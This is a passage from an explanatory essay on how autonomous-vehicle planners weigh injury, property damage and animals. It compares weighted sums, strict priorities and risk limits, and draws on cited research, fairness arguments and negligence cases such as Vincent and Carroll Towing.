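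Later that month Musk called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" and said Tesla had solved the problem and would release an update. He gave no date or data, according to a Daily Mail story reposted as Ghanamma's *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026). The same story reports that Waymo told NHTSA of at least nine crashes with animals between July 2025 and July 2026, six of them involving domestic animals, while Tesla reported one. Tesla's fleet is far smaller, so these counts don't show which company's cars are safer for pets. The counts probably also miss some collisions. Canada's Wildlife Collision Prevention Program notes that collisions with small animals are extremely common but rarely appear in official statistics, because they do little damage to property or people.

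If Musk's explanation is accurate, Tesla is giving up late-night fares partly to spare animals, which implies that it gives their lives some weight. The shorter hours could also protect people, because a car that can't detect a kitten in the dark may also miss a person lying on the road. Better detection alone would not show how the car responds to a kitten it has detected. A tester could find out by putting a realistic dummy cat on a closed road, first with nothing behind the car and then with another vehicle close behind. If the car stops only in the first test, it can detect the cat, and its software is weighing the cat's life against the risk of a rear-end collision.

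## Weighted sums, strict priorities and risk limits

A developer who has chosen values for injuries, damage and animals still has to decide how the planner should combine them. Most published proposals use a weighted sum, a strict priority, a risk limit, or a mixture of these.

With a weighted sum, the planner takes the path with the lowest:

cost = w₁ × h₁ + w₂ × h₂ + w₃ × h₃ + ...

Each h is the expected amount of one kind of harm, and each w is that harm's weight. The dollar calculations for the barrier example were weighted sums, with the value of each injury as its weight.

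With strict priority, the planner ranks the harms and keeps only the paths with the lowest h₁, which might be the chance of injury. If several paths tie, it compares them on h₂, perhaps property damage, and so on down the list. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because dictionaries order words by their second letter only when the first letters match.

With a risk limit, the planner solves a restricted problem:

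minimise cost, subject to chance of injury ≤ R_max

A planner with a risk limit rejects every path whose chance of injury exceeds the limit, then picks the one with the least expected harm from the rest. The designer also has to specify what the vehicle does when every path exceeds the limit.

### The three rules at the barrier

In the barrier example, which uses illustrative figures, braking carries a 0.44% chance of an injury (22% of 2%), and hitting the barrier carries none.

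Braking has the lower weighted sum in the earlier dollar calculation. Injury accounts for $437 of braking's $517 average cost, so the planner would hit the barrier only if the developer raised the injury values more than elevenfold ($4,920 ÷ $437).

Strict priority for avoiding injury makes the planner hit the barrier. A 0.44% chance of injury is greater than zero, so the planner never compares the damage. Across 10,000 such cases, this rule would add $49.2 million of damage to prevent 44 injuries.

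A risk limit can produce either result, depending on where it is set. If the limit is 0.5%, both options are allowed, and the planner brakes because braking does less damage. If the limit is 0.4%, braking is ruled out and the planner has to hit the barrier.

### Gerdes and Thornton's ranked collisions

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from the methods engineers use to keep a car on a path. A controller looks a short time ahead and chooses the steering that minimises a formula such as

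J = C₁ × (sum of squared distances from the path) + C₂ × (sum of changes in steering angle)

Raising C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car stray further. Gerdes and Thornton accept trade-offs like this for comfort and for most traffic laws, but not for collisions. If a collision costs a million times as much as a turn of the wheel, the calculation can become unstable and produce extreme manoeuvres. Such a formula also obscures the fact that avoiding the collision simply comes first. They therefore treat collisions as constraints, which the controller may not break if it has any alternative, and rank them:

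1. The car should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding this would break the first rule.
3. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding this would break the first or second rule.

Sometimes no path satisfies all three rules. The controller then uses slack variables to replace the strict constraints with very large penalties for breaking them, the largest being for the first rule. The scheme therefore becomes a weighted sum with very unequal weights in exactly the situations where the ranking matters.

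The rules refer to collisions because a car can sort objects into categories more easily than it can predict injuries. Gerdes and Thornton concede that a pedestrian's minor injury may cost society less than major property damage, but think people might accept some poor outcomes in return for a clear respect for human life. The rules treat property only as "any other object", whatever its value. They don't mention animals, so a cat would presumably fall into the same category as a traffic cone. A motorcyclist would presumably count as a vehicle and get no more protection than a truck driver.

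The rules are ambiguous in the barrier example. If being struck from behind counts as colliding with a vehicle, the second rule applies and outranks the third, so the car should hit the barrier. But Gerdes and Thornton describe the car's duty as not initiating a collision, and the following driver runs into the braking car. On that reading, the car should brake, even with a motorcycle behind it. In a footnote, they recognise that a car avoiding one accident could make another unavoidable, and suggest that communication between vehicles and a suitable choice of constraints could prevent this.

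### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019), by engineers at the self-driving company nuTonomy, describes a more flexible ranking. Each rule is a formula that scores how badly an outcome violates a requirement, with 0 for full compliance. For example, the score for harming people could be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so slowing down would lower the score even when the car can't avoid hitting someone.

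A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority, which may be incomplete. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on a higher-ranked rule. If every rule ranks above or below every other, the rulebook applies strict priority. Developers can also give two rules equal rank and use a weighted sum of their scores, or leave two rules unranked relative to each other.

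Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. They estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including "do not scare farm animals", arranged in about a dozen ranked groups. They put human safety at the top and left the order of the other groups open to discussion.

A rulebook can therefore include both property and animals without ranking one above the other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of an unranked pair. Leaving them unranked fairly reflects public disagreement, but a car may be unable to avoid both hitting a cat and scraping a parked van. Under Censi and colleagues' procedure, developers resolve such gaps until the order is complete, so the manufacturer will decide the ranking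 unless a regulator already has.

Small changes in the ranking can reverse a decision. In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, the planner of a test car travelling at 9.5 m/s (21 mph) received false data showing two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, moving slowly toward the car. The car could not brake hard enough to stop in time. When all collisions counted alike, the planner chose to swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that gave the car more room to slow down. When collisions that would be the car's own fault ranked as worse than those caused by others, the planner chose to stay in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against traffic.

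A fault-based ranking would probably make the car brake to avoid the barrier, since the driver behind is usually held responsible for a rear-end collision. A ranking that puts avoiding injury first would make it hit the barrier. Both are strict priorities, so a company that announces "safety first" hasn't specified which one it uses.

Researchers are still developing ranked rules. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies them to path planning, and *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) applies them to real-time vehicle control. *ScenicRules* (2026) describes a way to learn the ranking from people. An algorithm starts with a default order for groups of rules, then swaps the groups' priorities to match more of people's judgements about a set of paths. Such data might show whether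 people rank animals above property, but could not show how much damage a cat's life is worth, because a ranking gives only the order of priorities.

### The Geisslinger planner

A team at the Technical University of Munich built a planner with a risk limit and released its code. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes the planner's four steps. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), adds details and tests.

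1. The planner generates many paths for the next two seconds by combining different sideways positions and speeds. For each path and each road user, it multiplies the probability of a collision by a harm score between 0 and 1. The score is the chance of an injury of MAIS 3 or worse, estimated from factors such as mass, speed, angle of impact and whether the person has a vehicle around them.
2. It sorts the paths into four validity levels. From worst to best, these are physically impossible, leading to a collision, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
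3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best level that contains any. For valid paths, the cost is a weighted sum of risk, delay and discomfort. If there are no valid paths, only risk counts.
4. It takes the path with the lowest cost, follows it for a tenth of a second and starts again.

The risk part of the cost is itself a weighted sum. It includes the average risk to everyone involved, the differences between people's risks, and the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. It also gives somewhat less weight to the risk to people responsible for the danger, such as those who break traffic rules.

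Geisslinger set the first three weights using an online survey in which people chose nine times between two ways of spreading risk over two imaginary people. The average weights from 247 participants were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst harm and 11.7% for equality. Most participants were men in their twenties, and Germans were heavily overrepresented, so the averages are better treated as a demonstration of the method than as the public's view.

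The harm score leaves out property damage because the guidelines the team followed put people first, and the thesis does not cover animals at all. But property still affects the second step, where the planner ranks paths that lead to a collision below paths with too much risk. A path into the barrier counts as a collision, so if the car can stop before the barrier, the planner will brake, however likely the vehicle behind is to hit the car. If that vehicle is a motorcycle, a planner designed to put people before property would protect the barrier by endangering the rider. A developer could correct this by treating collisions that endanger nobody as valid and giving them a repair cost.

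The limit does work well in some cases. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, a car came up behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the planner chose to overtake. With a maximum risk of 1 in 10 million, it stayed behind the scooter, although it had no rule about overtaking. This result depended on the planner looking two seconds ahead, since it could not assess the danger properly with a one-second horizon.

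Geisslinger also tried different limits in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some of them designed to be dangerous. Without a limit, the collisions' harm scores totaled 15.21. A limit of 1 in 100,000 reduced the total to 12.00, but with a stricter limit of 1 in a million it was 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this increase to the simulated traffic, which followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so slowing down could cause a crash. Real drivers usually react, but the barrier example concerns cases where they don't react in time.

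The table compares the rules on the barrier example, first with a car behind and then with the motorcycle, when braking has a 1.6% chance of causing injury. Where a limit applies, the planner picks the path with the least property damage among those within the limit.

| Rule | Car behind | Motorcycle behind |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum in dollars | Brake | Hit the barrier |
| Strict priority for avoiding injury | Hit the barrier | Hit the barrier |
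| Injury limit of 0.4% | Hit the barrier | Hit the barrier |
| Injury limit of 0.5% | Brake | Hit the barrier |
| Injury limit of 2% | Brake | Brake |
| Gerdes and Thornton, counting every collision between vehicles | Hit the barrier | Hit the barrier |
| Gerdes and Thornton, counting only collisions the car initiates | Brake | Brake |
| Geisslinger's validity levels | Brake | Brake |

### Tiny risks under strict priority

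If braking carried a one-in-a-million chance of injury instead of 0.44%, strict priority would still make the car hit the barrier. A fleet following this rule would do about $5 billion of damage for each injury it prevented, and most of those injuries would be minor. Lower-ranked priorities would hardly ever affect the choice, because two paths almost never have exactly the same estimated risk. A planner that applied the rule to every decision might never start a trip, because driving always carries some risk of injury.

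Goodall identified a different danger in Gerdes and Thornton's ranking. Suppose a car is about to hit another vehicle. It can brake and have a slow collision, or accelerate and have a 1% chance of avoiding the collision. A rule that forbids collisions favours accelerating. Suppose also that the slow crash would change the car's speed by 7 mph and the fast one by 30 mph. According to Wang's curve for rear-end crashes, each occupant would have a 0.11% chance of a serious or worse injury if the car braked. If it accelerated, the chance would be 6.5%, nearly sixty times as high, even after allowing for the 1% chance of escape.

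This problem comes from ranking collisions instead of harm. The car would brake under a strict priority based on expected injuries, or under a rulebook that averaged the kinetic energy transferred to people over the possible outcomes. But with either change, it would still hit the barrier to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of injury.

The usual repair for that is to ignore negligible risks. Wongpiromsarn gives each rule a threshold and counts only the risk above it:

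counted risk = max(risk − threshold, 0)

If the threshold for injury is 0.5%, both options at the barrier have a counted risk of zero, so the planner compares the damage and brakes. In this case the repaired ranking gives the same answer as a risk limit, and Wongpiromsarn points out that limits on probability are a special case of the method.

Simply ignoring small differences between options would be less safe. Suppose a planner disregards any difference in injury risk below 0.1 percentage points, and has three paths to choose from:

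| Path | Chance of injury | Property damage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | $3,000 |
| B | 0.08% | $2,000 |
| C | 0.16% | $1,000 |

The planner prefers B to A and C to B, because in each case the risks are close and the damage is lower. But it prefers A to C, because the difference in their risks is too large to ignore, so its preferences form a cycle. With a fixed risk threshold of 0.1%, A and B both count as having no risk and C exceeds the threshold, so the planner picks B. Wongpiromsarn proves that measuring risk above fixed thresholds never produces such a cycle.

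The choice of threshold can still determine what the car does. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) approaches pedestrians on a sidewalk 25 metres ahead. If it keeps its speed, there is a 0.1% chance that it hits someone. Slowing gently raises this to 1%, because some pedestrians take the slowing as an invitation to cross. Stopping abruptly or moving a metre sideways removes the risk. The car therefore drives on if its designer tolerates a 0.1% chance of a collision, and stops or swerves if the limit is stricter. The example has no rule about vehicles behind, so stopping abruptly looks safer than it would be on a busy road.

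If a planner ignores a 1 in 100,000 risk of injury and its fleet repeats the choice ten million times, about 100 injuries would result. The planner would not accept even a dollar of property damage to prevent any of them.

### Large losses in a weighted sum

A weighted sum avoids these problems because every risk counts in proportion to its size. Its weakness is that enough property damage can outweigh almost any injury. Suppose the obstacle is an empty parked car worth $400,000, which a collision would destroy. A motorcycle is following so closely that it is certain to hit the vehicle if it brakes, and the rider would then have an 80% chance of injury, including a 10% chance of a serious one. At the values used for the barrier example, the motorcycle collision costs $307,880, so the planner brakes because that is less than the value of the parked car.

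Many small losses can have the same effect. If time is valued at $21.80 an hour, delaying about 117,000 people by one minute counts as much as one minor injury. This is the same trade-off between safety and mobility that Himmelreich saw in the choice of a speed, though some people find the comparison offensive. The parked-car case is harder to defend, because the rider faces a large, immediate risk and gets nothing in return.

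One repair is to make the weights rise more steeply with severity. If a serious injury counted for three times as much, the collision with the motorcycle would cost $606,080 and the planner would hit the parked car. The change would hardly affect ordinary choices. It would make no difference in the barrier example when only a car is behind, because that case includes no serious injuries. But if the parked car were worth $700,000, the planner would hit the motorcycle again, because steeper weights raise the property value at which it does so but don't eliminate that threshold.

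Large enough injury weights would imitate strict priority, but how large they must be depends on the situation. At the barrier, multiplying the injury values by a little over 11 is enough. If the chance of being struck were a thousand times lower, the factor would have to be about 11,400. Mathematicians have studied how large weights must be to reproduce a ranking, and *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) draws on that work. Knowing the required size helps an engineer who wants strict priority from software that can only minimise a sum. But in a planner meant to balance injury against damage, very large weights bring back the problem of tiny risks.

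### Edges and repeated risks under a limit

A risk limit can rule out sacrificing the motorcyclist, whatever the parked car is worth. It may also make a vehicle drive much like a human. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* cites research that found this, although only in surroundings where nothing else moved.

But a limit makes the planner very sensitive to small errors in estimated risk near the limit. If the maximum injury risk is 0.5%, raising the estimated chance of a rear-end collision from 2% to 2.3% makes the car hit the barrier. With the weighted sum, the car does not hit the barrier until the chance reaches 19%. A planner that counts only property damage below the limit would also accept a 0.49% chance of injuring someone to save one dollar. Counting injuries too, as Geisslinger and colleagues do, prevents that.

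A planner can also stay within a limit by splitting a risk into parts. If the limit is 0.25% for each path, the hard stop at the barrier fails because its risk is 0.44%. Two successive paths with a 0.22% risk each would both pass, although their combined risk is the same. A planner that looks only two seconds ahead and then starts again will split risks this way even if no one intends it. Geisslinger's planner also records only the highest risk to each road user at any moment on the path, so a long period at that level counts no more than a short one.

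A limit on the risk in each two-second period can allow a much larger risk over a whole trip. A 20-minute drive contains 600 such periods. If each carried a separate risk of 1 in 100,000, the limit that worked best in Geisslinger's simulations, the total would be about 0.6%, or 1 in 170 trips. Real cars would be far below the limit most of the time, but the limit would not guarantee that.

Adding up the risk over a trip would close this gap, but a car that had used most of its allowance would then have to treat the last cyclist it met more carefully than the first. Limiting the total risk for a fleet avoids this, provided the company works out beforehand how each car should behave.

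Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 barriers while a car is following and 1,000 while a motorcycle is following, and the company allows a total of 44 injuries. Braking saves $4,920 of damage each time, but causes an average of 0.0044 injuries with a car following and 0.016 with a motorcycle. Within that limit, the company saves the most by braking whenever a car is following and never when a motorcycle is, which uses up the whole allowance. A weighted sum would produce the same behaviour with any value per injury between $307,500 and about $1.12 million, so choosing a limit for the fleet amounts to choosing a weight for injuries. The company would also need separate allowances for minor and serious injuries, or the planner would treat them as equal.

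A limit on the fleet's total risk does not protect any particular person, since the company could meet it while exposing a few people to very high risks. To protect individuals, the company also needs to limit the risk to one person in a single encounter, measured over the whole encounter so that the planner cannot split a large risk into smaller ones that each fall under the limit. With the dollar weights and a limit of 1%, the planner would brake to avoid the barrier if a car were following, but would hit the barrier if a motorcycle were following. It would not injure the rider to save the parked car, however much the car was worth.

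## When one person's property is set against another person's safety

A weighted sum, a ranking of harms and a limit on a fleet's total risk all compare amounts of harm without considering who suffers it. In the barrier example with a car behind, braking hard costs $4,483 less on average than hitting the barrier, but the saving and the risk go to different people. Suppose the fleet owner would pay the full $5,000 for hitting the barrier, the owner and the driver behind would split the $4,000 of collision damage equally, and the driver behind would suffer any injury. Braking then leaves the owner $4,960 better off on average and the other driver $477 worse off, of which $437 is the expected cost of injury. These figures are illustrative, like the rest of the example.

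A calculation of expected cost adds the two results as if they belonged to one person. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to this in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) with the example of a gas leak in a factory. A repairman can stop the leak but has a 90% chance of dying. The factory could instead release the gas, giving each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means 10, yet Hansson argues that a rational person could refuse to send him because it would be unfair and infringe his rights. The objection is weaker at a barrier, where no single driver faces a risk close to 90%.

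### Whose property and whose injury

The property may belong to the fleet owner or to a third party, and the person at risk may be a passenger or someone outside the vehicle.

| Property the vehicle protects | A passenger bears the risk | An outsider bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The fleet owner's | It brakes hard for the barrier and may hurt the passenger's neck | It brakes hard for the barrier and the driver behind may hit it |
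| A third party's | It brakes hard to avoid denting a parked car | It passes close to a cyclist to avoid scraping a parked car |

If repair bills and injury risks were the same in all four cases, a weighted sum would give the same answer in each. Such a sum is easiest to justify when a private owner is alone in their own car with no one behind, because the same person gets the saving and bears the risk. A robotaxi passenger has at least chosen the ride and may pay a lower fare if repairs cost less. The driver behind did not choose the ride and gets no lower fare, so protecting the fleet owner's property at that driver's risk is the hardest to justify.

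The company gains less from protecting property that belongs to a third party. A parked car's owner and a cyclist both have no part in the trip, so a planner that weighs their losses impartially favours neither. The passenger has less reason to complain about a hard stop that protects a parked car than about one that protects the company's bumper, because the passenger's own trip put the parked car in danger.

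A designer could reflect these differences by discounting damage to the fleet's own property whenever an outsider bears the risk. At the barrier with a car behind, the discount would have to be very large, since the planner would still brake unless it counted each dollar of damage as less than about nine cents. With the motorcycle behind, the planner hits the barrier even without a discount.

### Hansson's questions

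Hansson's *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018) examines who gains and who loses by first sorting people according to whether they are exposed to the risk, benefit from it or decide on it. One person can have several of these roles, and some combinations are ethically suspect. Here are Hansson's seven questions about the roles, applied to the barrier and answered for the driver behind and for a passenger in the robotaxi.

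| Question | Driver behind | Passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Do the people exposed benefit from the risk? | Hardly | Yes, from the ride |
| Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? | Doubtful | More nearly |
| Could redistribution or compensation make it fairer? | Partly | Partly |
| Do the people exposed decide on the risk? | Only by choosing how closely to follow | Only by choosing to ride |
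| Do they have the relevant information? | No | Not unless the company publishes its weights |
| Are some of them impossible to inform or include? | Yes, nearly all | Some, such as small children |
| Does the decision-maker benefit from their exposure? | Yes | Yes |

The company makes the decision, keeps the savings and bears none of the injury risk. A human driver who brakes to avoid the barrier also makes the decision and saves money, but risks being hurt too, which gives everyone else some protection.

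A driver who follows too closely shares the blame for the danger and could remove their part of it by dropping back, so their complaint is weaker than it first looks. This reasoning doesn't apply to children in the back seat, who have no control over the gap.

Hansson concludes that exposing people to risk without their agreement is sometimes acceptable. Everyone has a right not to have others put their health or property at risk, but other considerations can override it. Requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed to it would outlaw nearly all driving, since a stranger's trip doesn't benefit the people it endangers. Hansson therefore permits a risk if it is part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to ...", where "her" refers to the person exposed. Drivers can then endanger each other slightly because all of them get to drive.

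Whether hard braking passes this test depends on what it is compared with. Robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, so the driver behind may well be safer than if there were no robotaxis. But compared with the same fleet programmed to hit barriers, drivers behind suffer 44 more injuries for every 10,000 barriers. Hansson added the word "equitable" to deal with a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside that society. By that reasoning, a company can't defend hard braking just because its fleet is safer overall. The test doesn't specify how large a share of the benefit is fair, so nobody could derive a weight from it.

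The economist W. Kip Viscusi would judge fairness differently. He argues in *Risk Equity* that equalising levels of risk serves as an excuse for inefficient policies, and that governments would save more lives by equalising the cost per life saved. For a planner, this would mean giving every person's injury the same weight. That rule would forbid a company from valuing outsiders' injuries below its customers'. But it would allow the company to keep $4,960 while the driver behind carries the risk, because the calculation would have given the proper value to both the money and the risk.

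### Damaging property to protect someone

Under the legal doctrine of necessity, a person may use or damage someone else's property to avert a more serious harm, but may owe compensation. The standard American example is *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.*, decided by the Supreme Court of Minnesota in 1910. In November 1905 a steamship, the Reynolds, finished unloading at a dock in Duluth during a storm with winds of 50 miles per hour. No tug would come, so the crew kept the ship tied up and replaced each rope as it wore through or broke. The waves threw the ship against the dock all night and did $500 of damage to the dock.

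The court found that the crew had acted prudently, and that casting off would have been reckless. It still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship by letting it damage the dock. If the ropes had broken without anyone's negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock, the shipowner would have owed nothing. Two judges dissented, arguing that the damage was an inevitable accident and that someone who contracts to moor ships accepts the risk of storms.

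The court also discussed Ploof v. Putnam, in which a dock owner in Vermont had to pay damages because his employee untied a boat that had taken shelter there without permission during a storm. Under the two cases, an endangered party may use another's property and the owner may not prevent it, but the party that uses the property must pay for any damage it causes.

Suppose a cyclist wobbles toward an autonomous vehicle on a narrow street, and the vehicle can make more room only by scraping a parked car, doing $1,500 of damage. The case for allowing the scrape is stronger than the shipowner's, because the vehicle would be protecting a person, while the ship's crew were saving property. At the U.S. Department of Transportation's injury values, the scrape is worthwhile if it removes more than about a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious injury.

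It is less clear who should pay. The shipowner paid for a benefit it had received, whereas here the cyclist receives most of the benefit. But it would be perverse to bill the cyclist when the company's vehicle squeezed into the gap and chose what to hit. The better reading is that the company should pay, which also stops it from treating parked cars as things it can hit for free. The dissenters' argument does little to help the company, because people who park on a street have no contract with it. And the company could hardly plead necessity if its vehicle had time to wait behind the cyclist.

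The owner of a barrier that has fallen into a traffic lane has a weaker claim to compensation than the owner of a parked car. The Supreme Court of Minnesota distinguished the dock from property that has to be destroyed because it is itself the source of the danger, and the fallen barrier fits that description.

The ruling concerns damage to property and does not permit anyone to endanger a person to save property. A company defending the hard stop at the barrier would have to argue that braking was reasonable under negligence law.

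### Sharing risk between the vehicle and everyone else

A planner can calculate the risk to its own vehicle separately from the risk to others. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf and colleagues compared three planners. The self-regarding one minimised the risk to its own vehicle, the other-regarding one minimised the risk to all other road users, and the collective one minimised the average of the two. Each planner also tried to keep to its route and target speed.

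The simulations covered 683 scenarios, of which 547 were T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 came from recordings of an American highway. They were repeated with different assumptions about how well other road users could predict the vehicle's movements. Compared with the self-regarding planner, the collective planner accepted about 7.5% to 8.7% more risk for the vehicle and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. In one left turn, the self-regarding planner went ahead of an approaching car, while the collective planner stopped and let it pass. At the T-junctions, the collective planner covered only about 1% less distance.

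The other-regarding planner had the worst total. It put its own vehicle at much more risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did. A company therefore doesn't have to sacrifice its passengers to treat outsiders better.

The result is less informative about property. Tolksdorf and colleagues measured expected collision severity by energy and put no money value on damage or injury. Their collective planner gives half the weight to the vehicle's own risk whether or not anyone is inside. An empty robotaxi risks only repair costs, so a designer who puts people first would want to give that risk less weight. The other vehicles in the simulation followed fixed paths and never reacted, so the percentages are uncertain for hard braking, where the outcome depends heavily on how the driver behind responds.

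### How people say they would share the risk

Krügel and Uhl asked people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other road users. Each of 1,807 participants saw one of 29 traffic situations and could move the car sideways in 99 steps. The middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a collision, and moving toward either side raised it at an increasing rate. Participants had to assume that any collision would kill everyone involved.

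On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, by about two steps for each extra occupant. They did much the same when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, although this raised their own chance of dying. Misunderstanding doesn't explain this, because 92% of the 108 participants in a follow-up correctly answered that the middle was the safest place for the car.

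When participants steered between a cyclist and a car with one occupant, they gave the cyclist slightly more room, but the difference was not statistically significant. They steered closer to the cyclist as the number of people in the car increased. On a real road, favoring the larger group this way could be a mistake, because the car's occupants would probably survive a sideswipe and the cyclist might not. The experiment excluded that difference by making every collision fatal.

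The sample was also less representative than it sounds. Krügel and Uhl reported in an earlier version that 4,104 people started, but only the 44% who answered two control questions correctly could finish. Still, the findings are unlikely to be unique to Germany. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) tested almost 11,000 people in eight countries and found very similar preferences, with the vast majority departing from the position that minimises accidents.

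These answers are evidence against a planner that protects only its own passengers. They don't support any particular weight for property, because nobody in the German experiment could avoid property damage by endangering a person. They also don't settle what is fair to someone who usually drives alone and would get a little less room on every trip.

### Whether compensation removes the unfairness

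The company could easily afford to compensate the people it injures. Braking for 10,000 barriers saves $49.2 million after subtracting collision damage, and the injuries that braking causes come to about $4.4 million at the department's values.

The robotaxi company could compensate the injured driver, but it might not. Insurers and courts usually blame a rear-end collision on the driver behind, so the driver with the injured neck might also have to pay for the robotaxi's bumper. Compensation would make the arrangement fairer only if the company promised to pay whenever its vehicle had braked to save property, without arguing about fault.

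The timing of payment matters too. Giving $437 to every driver behind would cost the same $4.4 million, but someone with a moderate injury would receive the same $437 as the thousands who were unhurt. Paying only the injured avoids this, but someone who already has a lasting injury might not think $667,400 makes up for it, and no payment can compensate a person who has died.

Money can make up for nearly everything the owner of a scraped car loses, which is less true of an injured person. When the expected costs are close, this is a reason for a planner to choose damaging property over endangering a person, even if the victim would be compensated either way.

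*What is a fair distribution of risk?* treats compensation as only part of the remedy. It proposes first checking whether the activity is justified, given the level and spread of its risks, and then combining consent, precaution and compensation for anyone left with a higher risk. The driver behind a robotaxi can't practically consent, so precaution matters more. The robotaxi could slow gently as soon as it detected a possible obstacle, which would warn the driver behind and make a hard stop less likely.

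### Cheaper cars and the people in them

Goodall worries that crashes could shift toward small, cheap cars, and a similar problem arises when a planner counts repair costs. If it must scrape one of two parked cars, it will always pick the one that is cheaper to repair. Compensation helps, but an old car may cost more to repair than it is worth, and an insurer may then offer its owner too little to replace it.

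Repair costs can also affect a stranger's safety. Suppose a parked car replaces the barrier and the motorcycle is still behind, so braking costs $6,158 on average. If a collision would do $4,000 of damage to the parked car, the planner hits it. If the parked car is a luxury model and the damage would be $12,000, the planner brakes and gives the rider a 1.6% chance of injury. The rider is in more danger because somebody else's car is expensive. A designer could prevent this by using one standard damage figure for all cars, just as the department uses one VSL for everybody, though the company would sometimes pay a larger repair bill.

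In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey expects richer people to have more access to autonomous vehicles at first. If those vehicles favoured their own occupants, poorer people in ordinary cars would bear more of the remaining danger. Berkey argues that companies should spread risk as equally as possible unless they have a compelling moral reason not to, such as reducing total harm. Pedestrians and cyclists should often bear less than an equal share because they impose little risk on others.

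One objection is that carmakers already sell large SUVs, which protect their buyers and endanger people in smaller cars. Berkey replies that this is troubling too, and that people overlook it because safer products usually harm nobody else. Another objection is that even autonomous vehicles that put their occupants first might make everyone safer than they are today. Berkey would accept such vehicles if the only alternative were no improvement, but doubts that it is, since buyers who learn how safe autonomous vehicles are should want them even without that priority.

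Berkey also thinks that minimising total harm will usually spread risk evenly, because nobody knows in advance who will be in which position in a crash. That is true of positions that change from trip to trip, but not of car size, because the driver of a small car is in one every day.

On Goodall's freeway, the best position within the lane depends on whether the autonomous vehicle is empty. Suppose it weighs 4,500 lb, the small car 2,500 lb and the truck 40,000 lb, and that any collision has a closing speed of 20 mph and the vehicles don't bounce apart. Hitting the small car changes the autonomous vehicle's speed by 7 mph and the small car's by 13 mph. Hitting the truck changes the autonomous vehicle's speed by 18 mph and the truck's by 2 mph. With passengers on board, moving toward the small car avoids the most violent outcome. With nobody on board, only the people in the other vehicles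 can be hurt, so the planner should move toward the truck. If the planner always assumed passengers were on board, an empty vehicle would move toward the small car and put the people in it at greater risk without protecting anyone.

These arguments don't show how often cheaper cars would be hit, because the crash rates in Berkey's chapter are imagined and Goodall's examples are hypothetical. A company could check by comparing how often its cars hit or nearly hit vehicles of different ages, weights and values, after adjusting for how often its fleet meets each kind.

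## Testing a choice with the Hand formula for negligence

Suppose an autonomous vehicle brakes hard for the fallen barrier, a driver runs into it from behind, and that driver sues over a neck injury. A court would have to decide whether braking was negligent, meaning it fell short of reasonable care. American lawyers often frame that question using the Hand formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented. The formula uses the same inputs as a planner's expected cost, so a company can use it to test a weight before anyone gets hurt.

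### The sinking of the Anna C

The formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a sunken barge. On January 4, 1944, the Anna C lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges moored outside it. A tug came to fetch a barge from the next pier. Two men from the tug adjusted the Anna C's lines, then cast off a rope that tied its group of barges to the group at the next pier. Soon afterwards the lines gave way and all six barges drifted off. The Anna C hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom, and the barge sank. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, whose job was to look after the Anna C, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier.

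The barge's owner wanted compensation, and the other companies replied that the owner had been careless too, by leaving the barge unattended. Judge Learned Hand went through decisions dating back to 1843 and found no general rule about absent bargees. He thought there could not be one, because the owner's duty depends on three things that vary with the time and place. They are the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if

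B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. The court held only that, in a harbor where crews were constantly moving barges, the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. It left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night, and suggested that custom might settle the matter. The owner could recover all of the damage from the propeller but only two thirds of the further damage from the sinking.

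### Why economists test each further precaution

Hand defined P as the chance that the barge would break away, but the court found that a bargee could not have prevented that, because the two men would have ignored his protests. He could have saved the barge only once it was leaking. It is therefore more useful to compare the burden of a precaution with how much it reduces the expected loss.

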